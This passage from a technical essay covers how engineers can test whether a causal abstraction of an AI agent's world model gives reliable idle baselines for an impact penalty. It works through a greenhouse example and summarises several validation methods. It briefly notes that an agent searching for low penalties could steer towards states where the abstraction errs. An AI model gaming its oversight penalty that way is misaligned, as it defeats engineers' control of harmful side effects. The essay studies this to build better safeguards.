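The compensating formulas show how IIA can miss an error completely. The real system doubles its input and then adds 3. The wrong abstraction triples the input, takes two thirds of that and adds 3. For an input of 3, the intermediate value is 6 in the system and 9 in the abstraction, but the output is 9 in both. Replacing each intermediate value with the one from an input of 5 gives an output of 13 in both. An impact measure that used the intermediate variable as a feature would be off by 50%.

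The last two rows of the table show the opposite of what the definition of IIA suggests. A swap should expose a missing effect on the output, and it shouldn't be able to insert a value that no input produces. The noise the benchmark adds to each variable may sometimes have produced such a value, though. Both results probably depend on which swaps the researchers sampled.

The case with the unreachable value is the closest to the greenhouse. An intermediate variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but ordinary inputs only ever make it 0 or 2. The system's output is on for 2 and 3, but the wrong abstraction also turns it on for 1. Testing only with observed values will never reveal this error. Drawing values from the abstraction's full range will, because it picks 1 a quarter of the time.

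The number of tests needed to find an error grows as 1/p, where p is the share of tests in which the error appears. In the greenhouse data p is zero, but idle rollouts can raise it. Suppose the network accounts for keepers and the abstraction doesn't, and each test compares their counts of live plants at a random hour in a 20-hour rollout from 20 °C. The counts differ from hour 16 to hour 20, so p is a quarter, and the chance that 11 tests all miss the error is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. An error that appears only in rollouts that begin during a power cut, say one in 500, would still take about 1,500 tests for a similar chance of finding it.

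Méloux and colleagues' measure, the causal abstraction error, adds noise to the variables an abstraction ignores. One version also draws values from the full range of the abstraction's variables, sets the detailed system to a matching state, runs both models and averages their disagreement. It can change several variables at once. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a wrong abstraction from a correct one. When the rule in a gene network's abstraction was reversed, drawing from the full range gave a higher error than drawing only from states that inputs could reach.

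This approach is harder to use on a learned world model. Méloux and colleagues built their maps by hand, so they knew which detailed state corresponded to each value. None of their systems was a trained network, and they compiled the transformer from a program. Sampling the full range can also produce combinations that would never occur at the baseline, such as a greenhouse at 0 °C with the heating at full power. In the case with the unreachable value, adding noise to the ignored variables sometimes pushed the system into the unreachable region. This raised the error of the correct abstraction and made the wrong one harder to spot. States from idle rollouts avoid much of this because they are the states the penalty would use.

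Measuring the error at increasing distances from the data also helps. Méloux and colleagues simulated 128 gas particles and compared their pressure with the predictions of the ideal gas law and the more detailed Van der Waals equation. At a low density of 0.05 in their units, the errors were 0.023 and 0.014. As the density rose, the ideal gas law became steadily worse, while the Van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 up to considerably higher densities. Above a density of 0.45, both had errors close to 1. Tests at low density would not have shown where either law fails. For the greenhouse, engineers could plot the abstraction's error separately for each idle hour, because an average over 20 hours would hide when it starts to fail.

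### Saying which states a score covers

The method that Asiaee calls certified interventional fidelity starts by stating what a score is an average over. The claim takes the form

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ]

where X is an input from a named distribution, I is an intervention from another named distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the network and the abstraction agree. The method then gives confidence limits for θ.

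Ordinary confidence limits are valid only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance. A tester who checks the results after every batch, and stops as soon as the lower limit passes 90%, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Asiaee therefore spreads the permitted 5% chance of error over every possible stopping point. After 5,000 tests, the simplest limits of this kind are 4.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.9 for limits that allow only one look.

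A more efficient version treats the tests as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each test that the true score is not 90%. If the true score is 90%, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. If the gambler does reach twenty dollars, the tester can rule out 90%. Other values can be ruled out the same way. For one abstraction that agreed with the original network on 98.4% of tests, this method certified a score above 90% after 93 tests, while the simpler limits needed 1,219.

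The same abstraction can be certified for one distribution but not for another. In Asiaee's experiment with digit recognition, several of the smaller networks were certified for a score above 90% when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, but none were when the chance was 50%. The choice of score also mattered more when swaps were more likely. In one comparison at 50%, counting equal answers gave 67.4%, while a score based on the networks' probabilities gave 57.8%. At 20% or less, the difference between scores was too small to detect.

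For the greenhouse, the named distribution could consist of idle rollouts. Each test would start from a state the agent actually visits, leave the agent idle for a random number of hours up to 20, and count as a success if the network's and the abstraction's counts of live plants differ by no more than five. A good abstraction wouldn't need many tests. When Asiaee compared the digit network with an exact copy of itself, 125 tests were enough to certify a score above 95%.

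Such a certificate would mean that the abstraction agrees with the network in at least 95% of idle rollouts from those starting states. Asiaee notes that the method estimates a chosen score and does not establish that the abstraction has captured the right causal structure. The remaining 5% of baselines could each be wrong by 100 plants, and an agent that searches for low penalties might steer towards the states where these errors occur. The certificate also depends on how the agent behaved when engineers collected the starting states. If further training changes that behaviour, the engineers need to run the tests again.

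Asiaee's weighting, which lets testers concentrate on likely failures, didn't save any tests in a comparison with plain random sampling. Sampling guided by earlier failures took a median of 118 tests to show that one abstraction scored below 70%, while random sampling took 88. Guided sampling took 3,800 tests to certify another abstraction above 90%, while random sampling took 1,217.

### Guarantees for conditions outside the tests

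Even a test on idle rollouts covers only the conditions that engineers put into it, such as last year's weather. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* offers a guarantee for a range of background conditions around those in the data. Its method looks for the worst conditions within a chosen distance and trains the abstraction's map to do as well as possible under them. The resulting bound is

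worst-case squared error ≤ average of ( m + r_H + r_L · ‖T‖ )²

where the average is over a list of interventions. For each one, m is the mismatch between the two models under the observed conditions. The budgets r_L and r_H limit how far conditions may shift in the detailed model and in the abstraction, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a difference.

Suppose the abstraction's temperature is the average of two thermometer readings, so T = (½, ½) and ‖T‖ is about 0.71. Suppose also that the current mismatch is 1 °C, the two readings shift by a combined distance of at most 2 °C, and the abstraction's own conditions stay fixed. Then the error can't exceed 1 + 2 × 0.71, or about 2.4 °C.

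The proof assumes that the map is linear. The training method also needs the causal graphs of both models and a known correspondence between their interventions. A second theorem shows how large the budgets must be when only a sample of the observed conditions is available. With more than two variables, the required budget shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Halving it takes 64 times as much data for six variables, and for a network state of 192 numbers the factor has 58 digits. The theorem gives no budget for a move to different conditions, so engineers have to choose one themselves.

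On images of coloured digits with heavy noise, a map trained without a budget had an average error of about 22,200. The theorem's budget reduced this to 215, and the best budget the researchers tried reduced it to 48. On real data from battery manufacturing, the theorem's budget reduced the error from 320 to 297, a small gain given that both figures had a standard deviation of around 150 or more. In a simulated lung-cancer problem where the researchers had deliberately mismatched some interventions, the theorem's budget increased the error from 306 to 459.

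For the greenhouse, this kind of guarantee could cover a colder winter than the one in the data. It would cover inaction only if inaction were on the list of interventions and engineers had samples of it. It wouldn't cover the keeper, because the keeper's heater is a missing mechanism, not a shift in background conditions.

A related method allows the mechanisms themselves to change. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) study when a causal conclusion from one setting holds in another. In their example, a trial has measured a treatment's effect in a city's hospitals, and doctors want to know the effect in a rural region. The classical theory either gives an exact formula for the effect in the new setting or shows that none exists, and the formula usually needs data from that setting. Felekis and colleagues can instead calculate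 an interval for the effect, even when there is no formula or no data from the new setting.

They look for one map that turns the results of every intervention in the old setting into the corresponding results in the new one. Finding a separate map for each intervention would be pointless, because such a map always exists: it can ignore the old distribution and sample from the new one. If no single map works exactly, they use the best approximate one, and its error determines the width of the interval.

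This could help engineers use old records. Suppose that before the agent arrived, the greenhouse had thinner glass. In the old records, each degree of cooling outside lowers the inside temperature by 0.5 °C, and each degree inside reduces growth by 4 grams a week, so a degree outside costs 2 grams. If the new glass changes the first number by at most 0.1, the cost is now between 1.6 and 2.4 grams. With more variables, the effect of a change can spread. Let W be the matrix of direct effects in a linear model and A = (I − W)⁻¹ the matrix of total effects. If the direct effects change by ΔW, the total effects change by

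A·ΔW·A + (A·ΔW)²·A + …

and the sum ends after finitely many terms because the causal graph has no cycles. A change in one mechanism therefore affects everything downstream of it.

Felekis and colleagues report that their intervals contained the true value on all their benchmarks, provided the permitted shift was as large as the real one. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be useful, and only a version that also assumed the shift's direction and size helped. The method requires a trustworthy model of the old setting, the same variables and causal graph in both settings, and a list of the mechanisms that may have changed. The explicit bounds are for linear models. A keeper who isn't among the variables, and who acts only at 10 °C, violates these assumptions, so the interval could exclude the true value without warning.

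### A test procedure for the greenhouse

Engineers could combine these methods as follows.

1. Define the quantity the penalty needs, such as the number of live plants after 20 idle hours, and how much error is acceptable.
2. Run idle rollouts in the network and find the hour at which they leave the data.
3. Compare the abstraction with the network at every hour, including hours outside the data, and report confidence limits for their agreement.
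4. Compare the network with real periods of inaction, from records made before the agent arrived or from tests in which the agent does nothing at randomly chosen times.
5. Report a range of impact for the hours that no real data cover.

For the second step, engineers can borrow a check from political science. Gary King and Langche Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, ask whether a counterfactual lies in the convex hull of the data, meaning that it equals a weighted average of observed cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They prove that the further a counterfactual is from the data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of model. A greenhouse at 10 °C fails the check because no weighted average of temperatures between 15 and 25 °C is that low.

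The check can also reject unusual combinations of values. Suppose the data contain a greenhouse at 15 °C and one at 25 °C, both with the heating on, and one at 15 °C after four idle hours. A greenhouse at 24 °C after three idle hours is outside the hull of these three points, although both values are within the observed ranges.

The check works better on a few named variables than on a network's internal state. If that state consists of 192 numbers, and each independently has a 1% chance of falling outside its observed range, about 85% of ordinary new states will fail. Passing doesn't prove that a prediction is right, because the check ignores variables that nobody measured.

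Only the comparison with reality could reveal the keeper to engineers whose network has never encountered one. Switching the heating off for half of all hours, chosen at random, would rarely produce a long idle period, so it's better to schedule whole blocks. A 12-hour block starting at 20 °C would be long enough. The network predicts 9 °C at hour 11 and 8 °C at hour 12, but the thermometer stays at 10 °C. Even without a keeper, the greenhouse would end the block 3 °C above the temperature at which the plants are supposed to die. The test finds a 2 °C error at hour 12, before it grows into an error of 100 plants at hour 16. Choosing the dates at random prevents the test from favouring sunny days, when the agent would have turned the heating off anyway.

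Old records can extend the comparison to periods that are too risky to create on purpose. If the greenhouse had a thermostat before the agent arrived, most of the records are of a heated greenhouse, and the useful ones are from nights when the heating failed. Suppose each such night kills either all the plants or none, and the plants survived all n of them. The lowest survival probability that fits this record at the 95% level is the s for which sⁿ = 0.05. The table uses the expected number of live plants as the baseline and shows the range of impact for clearing the beds (plan X) and heating as usual (plan Y).

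| Heating failures in the records, all survived | Live plants in the baseline | Impact of plan X | Impact of plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100 | 0–100 | 0–100 |
| 3 | 37–100 | 37–100 | 0–63 |
| 5 | 55–100 | 55–100 | 0–45 |
| 12 | 78–100 | 78–100 | 0–22 |

Five failures are enough to show that clearing the beds has the larger impact, though the size of that impact remains uncertain. A designer who only needs to rank two plans may therefore need much less data than one who needs an accurate penalty.

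### Old records, risky tests and wide ranges

These calculations assume that the old nights resemble a future night without the agent. The keeper may have retired since then, or may have stopped checking the greenhouse because the agent is so reliable. Engineers who know about new glass can allow for it with a method like that of Felekis and colleagues, but changes in people's habits are harder to list. The old records also describe a world before the agent was installed, which may differ from one in which it is present but idle.

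Deliberate idle periods avoid some of these problems but can do damage. The 12-hour block looks safe only because, in the abstraction, the plants die only below 5 °C, and that threshold is an extrapolation. If they die below 9 °C and there is no keeper, the test kills them. Engineers could lengthen the blocks by an hour at a time, use a few test plants, and turn the heating back on at the first unexpected reading. In a hospital or a power grid, even a short idle period might be unacceptable. Short tests also can't show what people would do after a week without the agent, and people who know about a test may behave differently during it.

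Where testing has to stop, the range can cover the whole scale, as in the first row of the table. Using the middle of the range sets the baseline at 50 live plants and gives both plans an impact of 50, while using the top gives both 100. Either way, the plans get the same penalty, so it no longer discourages the agent from clearing the beds. Engineers can pass such decisions to a person, collect more data on inaction, or choose a baseline closer to the data, though shorter comparisons are worse at catching slow harms.
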